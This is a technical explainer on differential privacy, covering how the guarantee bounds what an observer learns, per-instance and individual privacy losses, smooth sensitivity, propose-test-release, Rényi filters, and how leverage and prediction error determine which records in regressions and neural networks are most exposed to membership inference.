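People often think of privacy as a limit on what an observer learns. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius defined a disclosure as any release that lets someone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it. He recognised that eliminating such disclosures was not feasible.

Suppose an observer knows that a woman is five centimetres shorter than the average woman in her country. When a study publishes the average, the observer learns her height, even if the study never measured her. Dwork's 2006 paper, which coined the term "differential privacy", used an example about the height of the broadcaster Terry Gross. Any useful release teaches people some fact about the data, and an observer may already know something that links a person's secret to that fact. A limit on how much a release may change any possible observer's prior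 beliefs would therefore rule out every useful release. Dwork and Moni Naor proved a formal version of this result.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith instead compare two sets of beliefs that the same observer could hold after seeing the same output t. The observer starts with beliefs b(x) about the whole dataset x, including any dependence between records. Bayes' rule then gives

with the record: b₀(x | t) ∝ Pr[M(x) = t] · b(x)

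without the record: b_i(x | t) ∝ Pr[M(x₋ᵢ) = t] · b(x),

where x₋ᵢ is the dataset with person i's record replaced by a fixed default, such as a blank. In the second case, the observer knows that the mechanism made this replacement.

Suppose an observer knows that everyone in the survey except Ada and Byron is negative, and gives even odds that both of them have the disease. A release of 2 or more raises that probability from 50% to 73%. If Ada had submitted a blank record, the same release would have raised it to 62%, through Byron's record alone. Ada's record therefore accounts for 11 of the 23 percentage points.

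Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that pure differential privacy keeps the two sets of beliefs within e^ε − 1 of each other in total variation distance. This bound is loose. It is already 0.65 at ε = 0.5, and it limits nothing once ε exceeds about 0.69. Their proof also shows that the probabilities the two sets of beliefs assign to any dataset differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε), a bound that remains useful for larger ε.

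The theorem has a converse, with some loss in the constants. An observer who is unsure only about one person's record learns nothing from an output computed without it. Limiting the difference between this observer's beliefs with and without the record therefore limits what the observer can learn from the output computed with it, which by Bayes' rule bounds the ratio of output probabilities. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* lists the literature's three ways to isolate what a person's inclusion reveals: assuming this well-informed observer, assuming independence between people, and comparing with a counterfactual posterior.

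When delta is positive, the guarantee for beliefs is weaker. For small epsilon, Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the two sets of beliefs stay close for all n people at once, except with probability at most 4√(nδ). For 10,000 people, reducing this bound to 1% requires a delta of about 6 × 10^−10, far below a typical value of 10^−5.

The result also averages over datasets drawn from the observer's beliefs, so it can fail when those beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose an observer is certain that 39 of a hospital's 40 patients are negative and gives even odds on the last one, but all 40 are positive. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, a published count of 40 positives moves the observer's odds that the last patient is positive to about 19,000 to 1. If the hospital had left out her record, the odds would have stayed even. With Laplace noise of scale 2, the odds cannot exceed 1.65 to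 1.

The theorem already covers observers who believe that records are dependent. *Relations among different privacy notions* (2019) nevertheless objects that the Bayesian version may not work well for dependent records, and proposes an alternative. The disagreement is about which change to limit. In the survey, a critic may want to limit the rise from 50% to 73%, while Kasiviswanathan and Smith limit the difference between 62% and 73%.

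### What critics can still want

Under the causal reading, the guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. Kifer and Machanavajjhala themselves adopted this reading in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which they co-wrote. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026), written at Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office, likewise limits privacy to the confidentiality of collected data. This scope mirrors European and Swiss data protection law and excludes inferences that are possible without a person's record.

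*Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* describes an attack that can reveal a person's salary without breaking the guarantee. Public facts link the numbers of employees at different salary levels, so an attacker can turn m noisy counts into m estimates of a single count. With 1,000 estimates and independent Laplace noise of scale 2, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so rounding it almost always recovers the exact count. If the attacker knows everyone else's salary, this reveals Alice's. But Alice contributes to only one of the noisy counts, so releasing them all has ε = 0.5 under the add/remove relation. An attack that identifies her salary in nearly every run must therefore reach the same conclusion in at least about 60% of runs when the mechanism does not use her record.

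Mittal's concern about relatives remains, because an inference can harm people whether or not their own records made it possible. Liu and colleagues inferred users' locations in data from Gowalla, a location-based social network, by combining differentially private answers with information about friendships. But Liu told McSherry that their attacker gains information even when epsilon is 0. The output is then independent of the data, so some of the leakage they measured must come from background knowledge rather than the answers.

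Tschantz and colleagues discuss a model that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If its developers had trained it with differential privacy, no participant would have had much influence on it, but anyone could still apply it to a stranger's photograph. Staying out of the study would barely reduce that risk, so a worried person would have to persuade others to stay out too. They therefore consider the causal reading relevant to one person's decision to take part, and the associative reading relevant to the participants collectively. McSherry has asked critics to justify calling protection against such inferences "privacy", and in 2019 Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit reply.

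Analysts can address some of the critics' concerns within the causal framework by choosing a different intervention. If Ada's and Byron's records both change, group privacy limits the combined effect to 2ε. For Bob, the relevant intervention is his joining the network, which also affects the friendship he brought about. Estimating that effect requires a model of how people make friends, which analysts can't get by deleting records from the finished dataset. Neither approach could hide the link between smoking and cancer without defeating the purpose of the study.

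Dependence can also make a leave-one-out result misleading. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* examines a causal definition in which the data is drawn from a distribution and then one record is altered. It gives a counterexample from Adam Smith in which every record appears three times. The mechanism corrects any copy that differs from the other two, then publishes the entire dataset. Altering one record never changes the output, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 while exposing everyone. If a variant restored deleted copies instead, the leave-one-out difference would be zero for every record in such data. Ordinary differential privacy rules out both mechanisms because its bound must also hold for datasets in which a record has no copies.

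## One pair of datasets against every pair

Differential privacy bounds the largest difference over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. The difference for one particular pair can be much smaller, and it measures something people often want to know, such as how much publishing a particular model exposed a particular patient. Wang (2017) formalised this measure in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*.

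### Fixing the dataset and the record

A mechanism is (ε, δ)-per-instance differentially private for a dataset D and a record z in D if the inequality in the standard definition holds for D and D∖z, in both directions. For a chosen δ, the per-instance privacy loss ε(D, z) is the smallest ε for which this holds.

Under the add/remove relation, every pair of neighbouring datasets consists of some D and the same D without some z. A mechanism is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when ε(D, z) ≤ ε for every D and every z. The smallest epsilon it can claim at that delta is the supremum, or least upper bound, of all the per-instance losses:

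ε = sup ε(D, z), over all datasets D and all records z in D.

For some mechanisms, the supremum describes individual losses almost completely. The hospital's count with Laplace noise, for example, gives every diagnosed patient the same per-instance loss, whoever else is in the database. Wang cites counts as a case where the standard epsilon measures leakage correctly. For a median or a regression, the loss also depends on the other records, and the supremum can be much larger than anyone's loss in a particular dataset.

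Post-processing and composition work for per-instance losses as they do for the standard epsilon. When delta = 0, the loss for a group of two records is at most ε(D, z₁) + ε(D∖z₁, z₂), where the second term is the loss for z₂ on the dataset with z₁ already removed.

Other definitions fix only the dataset or only the record, or draw both from a probability distribution. *Individual Differential Privacy* (Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2017) fixes the dataset and protects every record that could change in it. The other rows of the table below follow a comparison by Wang.

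| Definition | Dataset | Record | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Every dataset | Every record | Epsilon and delta |
| Personalised | Every dataset | One fixed record | Epsilon and delta |
| Individual | One fixed dataset | Every record | Epsilon |
| Per-instance | One fixed dataset | One fixed record | Epsilon and delta |
| Random | Random draw; the bound holds with high probability | Random draw; the bound holds with high probability | Epsilon and delta |
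| On-average KL | Average over random draws | Average over random draws | KL divergence |

Random and on-average KL privacy require an assumption about where the data come from, and both can be satisfied even when a few people are badly exposed. If one patient in 1,000 has a KL divergence of 5 and the others have 0, the average is 0.005.

### A median that passes every leave-one-out check

Suppose a school publishes the exact median of its students' test scores, which range from 0 to 100. Let D₅ be a dataset with five 0s and three 100s. With eight scores, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth, which are both 0. Removing a 0 leaves four 0s and three 100s, and removing a 100 leaves five 0s and two 100s. The median is still 0 in both cases, so every per-instance loss is zero.

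Let D₄ be the neighbour with four 0s and three 100s. Removing a 0 from D₄ leaves three of each and changes the median from 0 to 50. No finite epsilon allows a noiseless output to change between neighbouring datasets, so the exact median is not differentially private, even though it passes every leave-one-out check on D₅.

Checking additions as well would not have revealed the problem. Adding any score from 0 to 100 to D₅ also leaves the median at 0, so D₅ meets the individual definition with epsilon = 0. Soria-Comas and colleagues accept this consequence. They give an example of four 0s and a 1, where no single person affects the median, and conclude that the data holder can publish the median without masking.

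The local sensitivity of a quantity at D is the most it can change between D and any neighbour of D. For the median, it is 0 at D₅ and 50 at D₄. The global sensitivity is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset, which is 50 here. (With an odd number of records under the replace-one relation, it is the full range of 100.) Laplace noise with a scale equal to the global sensitivity, 50, gives epsilon = 1. Its standard deviation is about 71, which makes the published median nearly useless on a range of 0 to 100.

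### When the amount of noise reveals the data

Scaling the noise to the local sensitivity instead can reveal whether a student's record is in the data. The school would add no noise to the median of D₅, so it would always publish exactly 0. On D₄, it would add Laplace noise of scale 50, which has zero probability of producing exactly 0. An observer who knows every record except whether a fifth student scored 0 would therefore know that the student's record is in the data if the output is exactly 0, and that it is not otherwise. The median is 0 for both datasets, so the observer learns this entirely from the noise.

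Soria-Comas and colleagues give a similar example to explain why this practice fails standard differential privacy, but their own definition allows it. Their proof compares D with its neighbours using the amount of noise chosen for D throughout, although the school would choose a different amount for a different dataset. If the mechanism includes the rule for choosing the noise, the fifth student's per-instance loss on D₅ is infinite.

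Wang warns against setting noise by per-instance sensitivity because doing so creates a new algorithm with different per-instance losses. The same objection applies to the method in *Noise Variance Optimization in Differential Privacy* (Ryu, Jang and Yang, 2024), which sets a separate amount of noise for each record in a given dataset so that all the records meet a per-instance bound. The paper reports average improvements of up to 99.53% in KL divergence over the conventional method. But the bound covers only that dataset, and the amounts of noise depend on its records.

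### Smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release

Noise can depend on the data safely if its amount changes only slightly from one dataset to the next. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, a full version of work from 2007, achieve this with the *smooth sensitivity*:

S(D) = max over all datasets D′ of LS(D′) · e^(−β·d(D, D′)).

Here LS is the local sensitivity, d is the number of records in which two datasets differ, and β > 0 sets how quickly a dataset's influence on S(D) falls with its distance from D. S(D) is at least as large as the local sensitivity at D, because D′ can be D itself. Moving from D to a neighbour changes every distance by at most 1, so it changes S by a factor of at most e^β.

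With β = 0.1, the smooth sensitivity of the median is 50 at D₄ and 50 · e^−0.1, or about 45, at D₅, so the school must add nearly as much noise for D₅ as for D₄. The method helps more when it would take many removals to change the median. With 75 scores of 0 and 24 of 100, someone would have to remove 50 of the 0s before one more removal could change the median, so the smooth sensitivity is 50 · e^−5, or about 0.34.

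The noise must also have a suitable shape. If two Laplace distributions have different scales, the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tails, so Laplace noise cannot give pure differential privacy here. Soria-Comas and colleagues use a distribution whose density falls off like a power of the distance from zero. Rescaling it changes the density by a bounded factor, but very large errors are more common than with Laplace noise. The method also requires a bounded range of values, and incomes, for example, have no natural upper limit.

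Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei introduced another repair, *propose-test-release*, in 2009. It has three steps:

1. The analyst proposes a limit on the local sensitivity.
2. The mechanism measures how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded the limit, and adds Laplace noise to that distance.
3. If the noisy distance is large enough, the mechanism releases the result with noise scaled to the proposed limit. Otherwise, it refuses to answer.

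Suppose the school proposes a limit of 0, with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.000001. One record changes the distance by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to the distance makes the test private. The school answers only if the noisy distance exceeds ln(1/delta), or about 13.8. If changing one record can move the median, the true distance is 0, and the test passes with probability 0.0000005, which is less than delta.

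The larger dataset is 50 records away from the nearest unsafe dataset, so it passes the test almost every time, and the school can publish the exact median. D₅ passes about once in 700,000 attempts because it is one record away from D₄. The distance can be much harder to compute for other quantities. Wang notes that Dwork and Lei's method for regression takes time exponential in the number of variables.

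### How much smaller the per-instance loss can be

Another approach is to fix the noise before seeing the data and calculate the per-instance losses afterwards. Wang tested this with a simulated linear regression. The mechanism computed the coefficients of a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 to each. Each record's feature vector had length 1, its outcome lay between −1 and 1, and delta was 0.000001.

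The worst loss that any possible record could have on that dataset was about one-sixth of the standard epsilon. The losses for people actually in the dataset were less than a tenth of it. A person's loss depends on how unusual their features are and how badly the rest of the data predict their outcome. Wang drew the data from a linear model with Gaussian noise, so few records were extreme. A dataset with more extreme records could show a smaller gap between these losses and the standard epsilon.

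The gap can also be infinite. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, fitted a linear regression to wine-quality data without restricting the coefficients. The method they used has no finite standard epsilon in that setting, but they could still calculate finite losses for the wines in the data.

### The loss is itself private information

If the school publishes an exact median of 0 and adds that every per-instance loss is zero, readers can rule out D₄, for which some losses are infinite. The loss ε(D, z) generally depends on the entire dataset, so Wang advises the data holder to keep each loss confidential, even from the person whose record it describes.

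Redberg and Wang show how badly such a disclosure can go wrong. They define the *ex-post* per-instance loss as the absolute value of the privacy loss for one pair of datasets at the output a mechanism actually released.

Suppose a hospital's true count is 40 and it publishes 41.3, using Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. A woman with the diagnosis, who knows that her record is not in the database, asks what her loss would be. Adding her record would raise the count to 41, so the hospital tells her

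|2 · 41.3 − 40 − 41| / (2 · 2²) = 0.2.

She does not know that the count is 40, but she can solve for it. The two solutions are 41.3 − 0.5 ± 4 · 0.2, or 40.0 and 41.6. A count must be a whole number, so it is 40, the exact figure the noise was meant to hide.

To avoid this, Redberg and Wang publish a function instead of a list of privacy losses. Anyone can enter their own record and get an upper bound on their privacy loss that holds with high probability. The function is for models trained by objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the quantity that training minimises. For these models, the privacy loss depends on other people's records only through the released model and two other quantities. One measures how unusual a person's features are relative to the data, and the other combines the gradient of that person's training loss with the gradient for the whole dataset.

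The function can protect these quantities by replacing them with general bounds that do not depend on the confidential data, which uses no extra privacy budget. It can also use noisy estimates, which are more precise but use some of the budget.

Redberg and Wang compared these methods on a model that predicted credit card defaults from 30,000 clients' records, with a total epsilon of 1. General bounds let them use all of the epsilon for the model. For the noisy estimates, they used 0.2 for the model and 0.8 for the two quantities. The reported losses were then closer to the true ones, but the model was noisier. They recommend the general bounds for models of this type unless someone needs especially accurate reports.

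### Tracking each person's loss over many steps

Many analyses use the same data repeatedly, and each step depends on earlier outputs. Standard accounting assigns everyone the worst-case privacy loss at each step. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, track each person's loss separately and stop using a record when its privacy budget runs out.

Suppose an app publishes daily counts of the users who did some activity, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10. At order α = 2, one user's record causes a Rényi divergence of 0.01 on days when that user is counted and 0 on other days. With a budget of 0.1, standard accounting allows ten daily counts in total. Individual accounting lets the counts continue indefinitely, but excludes each user once they have been counted ten times.

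Ordinary composition theorems assume that the loss at each step has a fixed bound, but a person's future losses depend on outputs that nobody has seen yet. Feldman and Zrnic prove that adding up the losses still works for Rényi divergence. If ρ_t is the person's loss at step t, given the earlier outputs, the expected αth power of the likelihood ratio grows at that step by a factor of at most e^((α−1)ρ_t). Dividing the αth power of the ratio by these factors gives a quantity whose expectation starts at 1 and never rises. If the losses always add up to at most B, the divergence for the entire sequence is therefore at most B.

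A *Rényi filter* enforces this limit. Before each step, it calculates every record's next loss and leaves out any record whose loss would then exceed B. Because the limit holds for every possible dataset, the whole procedure satisfies ordinary Rényi differential privacy at level B.

The filter's losses must cover every dataset that contains the record, as in the personalised definition. (Feldman and Zrnic call this version "individual", although Soria-Comas and colleagues use that word for a fixed dataset.) Suppose the filter used per-instance losses instead, and dropped Ana's record after step 5. Her earlier presence would have affected everyone else's running total, and so might determine whether Ben's record was still in use at step 6. The output of step 6 could then reveal information about Ana even though her record was no longer in use.

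If the losses cover every dataset, Ben's total depends only on his own record and the outputs already published. The analyst can therefore show Ben his total without exposing anyone else, but must not show it to others, because it depends on his record.

The filter guarantees privacy for any number of steps, but accuracy falls as people drop out. In the app, later counts cover only users who still have budget left. The method is useful for training models, where many records affect a typical step much less than the worst case allows. Feldman and Zrnic apply it to noisy gradient descent, and *S-BDT* (2023) applies it to boosted decision trees.

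### Removing the most exposed records

Deleting the records with the largest per-instance losses may not solve the problem, because each loss depends on the other records, and deletions can raise the losses of the people who remain. The exact median is an extreme case. Nobody in D₅ has any loss, but if one student with a 0 leaves, the dataset becomes D₄, and each of the four remaining students with a 0 has an infinite loss.

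*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder version of this effect in neural networks. The researchers trained image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled pictures. They ran a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given picture was in a model's training data by comparing the model's confidence on the picture with that of other models trained with and without it. Using 200,000 models, they ranked the pictures by how often the attack guessed correctly, deleted the 5,000 most exposed, and repeated the experiment.

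They set the attack to wrongly flag only 0.01% of pictures that were not in the training data:

| Pictures attacked | Share of training pictures detected |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed, before the deletion | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the deletion and retraining | 0.6% |

The deletion therefore left the remaining pictures about six times as easy to detect as expected. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, because removing one layer of exposed records reveals another.

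They ruled out several other explanations. Two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures, so the rankings were not just noise. Deleting 5,000 random pictures barely affected the attack, so the smaller dataset was not the cause either. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicates. Finally, they tested whether the deleted pictures had been using up the network's capacity to memorise, by replacing them with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from another dataset. The replacements did not protect the remaining pictures.

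Much of the protection came from a few similar pictures. Carlini and colleagues measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, on ten pictures that had become much more exposed. Deleting all 5,000 pictures had raised the average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting 25 pictures chosen for each target produced more than half of that increase. For ten randomly chosen targets, the same method raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42, so most pictures depended less on a few others.

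These results come from small image classifiers trained without differential privacy, and an attack measures exposure only indirectly. But they show that a record's risk depends on both the record and the rest of its dataset, as *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, also concludes. A low score in a privacy audit can therefore become out of date when other people withdraw their data. Someone could also request the deletion of chosen records to expose a particular person. Under differential privacy, deletions can still change a person's privacy loss but cannot raise it above epsilon, because the bound also covers the smaller dataset.

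### The case for each kind of number

Soria-Comas and colleagues argue that the standard definition is stricter than necessary. In their view, the data holder only answers questions about the dataset it has, so protecting people in datasets that do not exist adds noise for no benefit. Their definition gives up the protection of groups, which they regard as a by-product of the standard definition rather than part of its purpose.

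Wang adds that some worst cases may not matter. Suppose a township publishes its average household income with enough noise to protect its residents. If the richest person in the world lived there, the average would be enormous, so readers can tell from the published figure that this person lives elsewhere. Under the standard definition, that is a privacy failure, but the richest person in the world is unlikely to mind.

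Per-instance losses also help explain why attacks often extract much less information than a large epsilon allows. *Probing the Transition to Dataset-Level Privacy in ML Models* (LeBlond, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) uses these losses to rank a single released model's training records from most to least exposed.

Averages can be useful when designing a mechanism. Sakata and Tanzawa (2026), in *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms*, argue that rare, pathological datasets dominate worst-case bounds. They calculate the on-average KL divergence for LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. They find that adding too much noise to the objective can make the estimate less stable and more sensitive to a single record. Their analysis assumes random Gaussian features and very large datasets, and gives no bound for any particular person.

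The best argument for the worst case is that privacy promises are made when people decide whether to contribute their data, before anyone knows what the final dataset will be. Soria-Comas and colleagues reply that a trusted data holder will know the dataset by the time it answers questions, and can adjust the noise then. But if the noise is fixed in advance, the per-instance loss varies with the data, so the holder cannot promise that it will be small. If the holder instead adjusts the noise to keep its promise, the amount of noise can reveal the data, as it did with the median. Smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release avoid this problem only by taking other datasets into account.

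The same difficulty affects other decisions based on per-instance losses. LeBlond and colleagues suggest using the losses to find an epsilon below which extra noise brings no practical benefit for a given dataset. An epsilon chosen this way depends on the data, so it can itself leak information. Wang presents per-instance privacy as a tool for analysis, not as a replacement for differential privacy. A hospital can use it to study a release whose noise it fixed in advance, as long as it keeps the results confidential. If the hospital publishes a model only when every patient's loss is below 1, the decision to publish also reveals something about the patients.

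## Which records change a fitted regression most

In a linear regression, people with unusual features and badly predicted outcomes tend to have the largest per-instance losses. A short formula shows why by giving the change in the least-squares coefficients from removing one record, without refitting the model.

### The effect of one record on the coefficients

Each record has a vector of features x and an outcome y. A linear regression predicts y as xᵀθ, the sum of the features weighted by the coefficients θ. Let G be the sum of xxᵀ over all the records, known as the Gram matrix, and let b be the sum of xy. With a single feature, G is just the sum of the squared features. Least squares minimises the sum of squared prediction errors, and the minimum satisfies

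Gθ = b.

Removing one record (x, y) subtracts xxᵀ from G and xy from b, so the refitted coefficients θ₋ satisfy

(G − xxᵀ)θ₋ = b − xy.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives G(θ − θ₋) = x(y − xᵀθ₋). The term y − xᵀθ₋ is the leave-one-out error e₋, which is the error that a model fitted without the record makes on it. Therefore

θ − θ₋ = G⁻¹x · e₋.

The *leverage* of the record is h = xᵀG⁻¹x. It measures how unusual the record's features are relative to the rest of the data. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all n records add up to the number of coefficients p, so the average is p/n. Multiplying the formula above by xᵀ shows that including the record moves the model's prediction for it by h · e₋. The error that remains after training, called the residual, is therefore

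e = (1 − h) · e₋.

A record with high leverage pulls the fit towards its own outcome, so its residual can be small even if a regression fitted to the other records predicts that outcome badly. When the leverage is 1, the residual is always zero.

### A slope with and without one record

Suppose a regression has one feature and no intercept, and the squared feature values of all records but one add up to 99. If the remaining record has x = 1, the total is 100, and with a leave-one-out error of 1, including the record shifts the slope by 1 · 1/100 = 0.01. If it has x = 10, the total is 199, and with a leave-one-out error of 5, including it shifts the slope by 10 · 5/199, or about 0.25.

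Suppose the analyst adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the slope before publishing it. An observer who knows all the other records can calculate the slope with and without the target record, and guess whichever is closer to the published value. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* notes that an attacker's error rates against Gaussian noise have an exact formula, which depends only on the shift divided by the standard deviation. If the target record is equally likely to be included or left out, the best guess is right with probability Φ(shift/(2 · 0.1)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

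| Feature x | Leave-one-out error | Leverage | Shift in slope | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 52% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 60% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 60% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.251 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 52% |

The last row shows that high leverage does not always mean high exposure. At x = 100, changing the slope by 0.01 moves the prediction by 1, so the regression can correct an error of 1 there with little change to the slope. Leverage measures a record's effect on its own prediction, which can differ greatly from its effect on the published coefficients.

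### From the shift to a per-instance loss

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the exact condition for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For a pair of datasets whose results differ by a distance Δ, the inequality holds in both directions if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

At delta = 0.00001, the per-instance loss is about 0.34 for the record with x = 1 and an error of 1, and about 13.3 for the record with x = 10 and an error of 5.

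An older and simpler rule sets ε = (Δ/σ) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), but its proof covers only ε below 1. The rule gives 0.48 for the first record, which is valid but higher than necessary, and 12.2 for the second, which is too low. Balle and Wang prove that the rule's relationship between noise and ε cannot hold for large ε.

With several coefficients, the shape of the noise also matters. Suppose the noise has covariance A⁻¹/γ, where A is a fixed matrix and γ is a number that sets the overall scale. For epsilon below 1, the standard rule becomes

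ε = √(2γ ln(1.25/δ)) · |e₋| · √(xᵀG⁻¹AG⁻¹x).

(Wang prints this rule with γ outside the square root and without the 2. This appears to be a slip, because the same noise would then have a different epsilon depending on how one divided it between A and γ.)

Wang compares three choices of A. Equal noise in every direction leaves people with unusual features more exposed. If A is close to G, the loss is proportional to |e₋| · √h, so leverage and prediction error alone determine who is most exposed. If A is close to G², the loss no longer depends on leverage, and for features scaled to length 1 it depends only on prediction error. Wang calls this choice "democratic". The formula applies only if A does not depend on the data.

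### Why the worst case has no limit

Differential privacy requires a bound on the shift for every possible dataset and record, and ordinary least squares has none. If features and outcomes can be arbitrarily large, the example above could include a record with x = 1,000. Its leverage would be 0.9999, so the fitted line would pass almost exactly through it. An outcome of 5,000 would make the slope about 5, and an outcome of 5,000,000 would make it about 5,000. Wang cites a 2015 result by Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett that no differentially private algorithm can in general release regression coefficients with useful accuracy if the data are unbounded.

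One record can greatly change a fitted slope even when all values lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a line through the origin is fitted to a single record with x = 0.001 and y = 1, which gives a slope of 1,000. Adding a record with x = 1 and y = 0 reduces the slope to about 0.001. The change is large because the first record's x was close to zero, so the data barely determined the slope. With several features, the same problem arises when the Gram matrix is nearly singular, meaning that the records hardly vary in some direction, for example because two columns contain almost the same information.

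A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the quantity the fit minimises, makes the bound finite. The formula for the shift still holds, with G + λI in place of G. But the bound can be far larger than any shift likely in practice. Suppose 10,000 records all have x = 0.01 and y = 1, and λ = 1. The ridge slope is 50. Adding a record with x = −1 and y = 1, which has a leave-one-out error of 51, moves the slope by 17. Even without a penalty, every record's shift is finite for a given dataset whose Gram matrix is not singular.

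### Other smooth models

Wang extends the formula to models that minimise a smooth loss ℓ, with or without a penalty. For a record z,

θ − θ₋ = −H̄⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ₋, z).

Here ∇ℓ(θ₋, z) is the gradient of the loss on z for the model fitted without it. H̄ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the full training objective, averaged along the straight line from θ₋ to θ. In least squares, the gradient is −2x · e₋ and the Hessian is 2G everywhere, so the result reduces to the formula above. For most losses, the gradient is larger when the model predicts the record badly. The result covers logistic regression and networks with smooth activation functions, if H̄ has an inverse. It doesn't cover LASSO or networks with the ReLU activation, whose slope changes abruptly at zero.

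This formula is exact, but it is no shortcut, because calculating H̄ requires both fitted models. Two common approximations need only θ, the model trained on all the data:

- The *influence function* multiplies the record's gradient at θ by the inverse Hessian of the full objective.
- The *Newton step* uses the inverse Hessian of the objective without the record.

For least squares, the Newton step gives the exact shift from removing a record. The influence function gives only a fraction 1 − h of that shift, where h is the record's leverage, so it underestimates most for the records with the highest leverage. For the record with x = 10 and an error of 5, it estimates a shift of 0.125, while the exact shift is 0.251.

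For other models, the Newton step is also usually approximate, because the Hessian changes as the parameters move. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) credits Daryl Pregibon with observing in 1981 that the Newton step is remarkably accurate for logistic regression. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, when k random records are removed from a dataset of n, the Newton step's error is of order kd/n², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. Doubling the dataset therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. However, the Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for each set of removed records.

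LeBlond and colleagues used a different shortcut for logistic regression with a ridge-type penalty. Earlier work had shown that the refitted coefficients must lie within a sphere that has the original coefficients on its surface. They estimated the refitted coefficients as the point on the sphere opposite the original ones. With six features from the Adults dataset of census records, the error was always less than 0.2% of the true shift, but the method was less accurate when they scaled the data differently.

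### When the attacker does not know the other records

Many attacks use only a model's error on the target record, because models tend to predict their training data better than other data. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, analyse this signal for linear regression. They fix one record and draw the other n − 1 at random, with Gaussian features and outcomes that follow a linear model plus Gaussian noise. They then compare the squared error on the fixed record when the training data includes it and when it does not.

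In any one dataset, the first squared error is (1 − h)² times the second. Averaged over the random draws, the gap between them is approximately

2u²h̄/(n − p).

The *population leverage* h̄ is the squared distance of a record's features from the population average, relative to how much features vary in the population. The *structural error* u is the difference between the record's outcome and the prediction of the true linear model.

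For example, let n = 1,005 and p = 5. A record with the average population leverage of 5 and a structural error of 1 has a gap of about 0.01. A record with a population leverage of 20 and a structural error of 3 has a gap of about 0.36. Both gaps shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the true model predicts a record perfectly, the 1/n term is zero and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

Dorseuil and colleagues also derive the best attack of this kind for large datasets. It classifies the record as training data if the error is below a threshold. For a given population, dataset size and false-alarm rate, its success depends only on the record's population leverage and structural error.

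These results describe the risk from an attack but don't give an epsilon. All the randomness comes from redrawing the other records, and the regression adds no noise. To an observer who knows the other records, a shift of 0.01 in an exact slope is therefore as revealing as a shift of 0.25, and epsilon is infinite for both. A larger dataset shrinks the average gap, but epsilon remains infinite.

### Finding exposed records in neural networks

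The last layer of most neural networks is linear. The earlier layers turn an input, such as a picture, into a vector of learned features, and the last layer makes a prediction from them much as a regression would. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore apply the two approximations to the last layer alone. For a classifier with two classes, the Newton version of their score is

(y − q)²/(q(1 − q)) · h/(1 − h),

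where y is the label, 0 or 1, q is the predicted probability of label 1, and h is a version of leverage that gives more weight to records with uncertain predictions. The influence-function version leaves out the division by 1 − h. Both estimate how much the loss on a record would rise without it, and an analyst can calculate them from a single trained model.

These estimates of the loss can be too low for records with high leverage, even in linear regression. For the record with x = 10 and an error of 5, the true rise in squared error is 18.8. The Newton estimate is 12.5 and the influence-function estimate is 6.2, because both approximate the loss as linear. The researchers use the scores to rank records, and the ranking may still be correct.

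To test the ranking, they measured how often a strong membership inference attack correctly guessed whether each record was in the training data. The attack required training 200 models per setting, each on a random half of the data. They checked how many of the 1% most exposed records were among the 5% with the highest scores, which would include 5% of them on average if the scores were random. The table compares the Newton score with two simpler measures, a record's training loss and the length of its gradient, averaged over 16 models.

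| Data and model | Training loss | Gradient length | Newton score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, ridge regression | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 74.9% |
| Energy use of buildings, neural network | 12.5% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, small network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 36.8% |
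| Blood cell images, last layer only | 74.3% | 82.3% | 90.4% |
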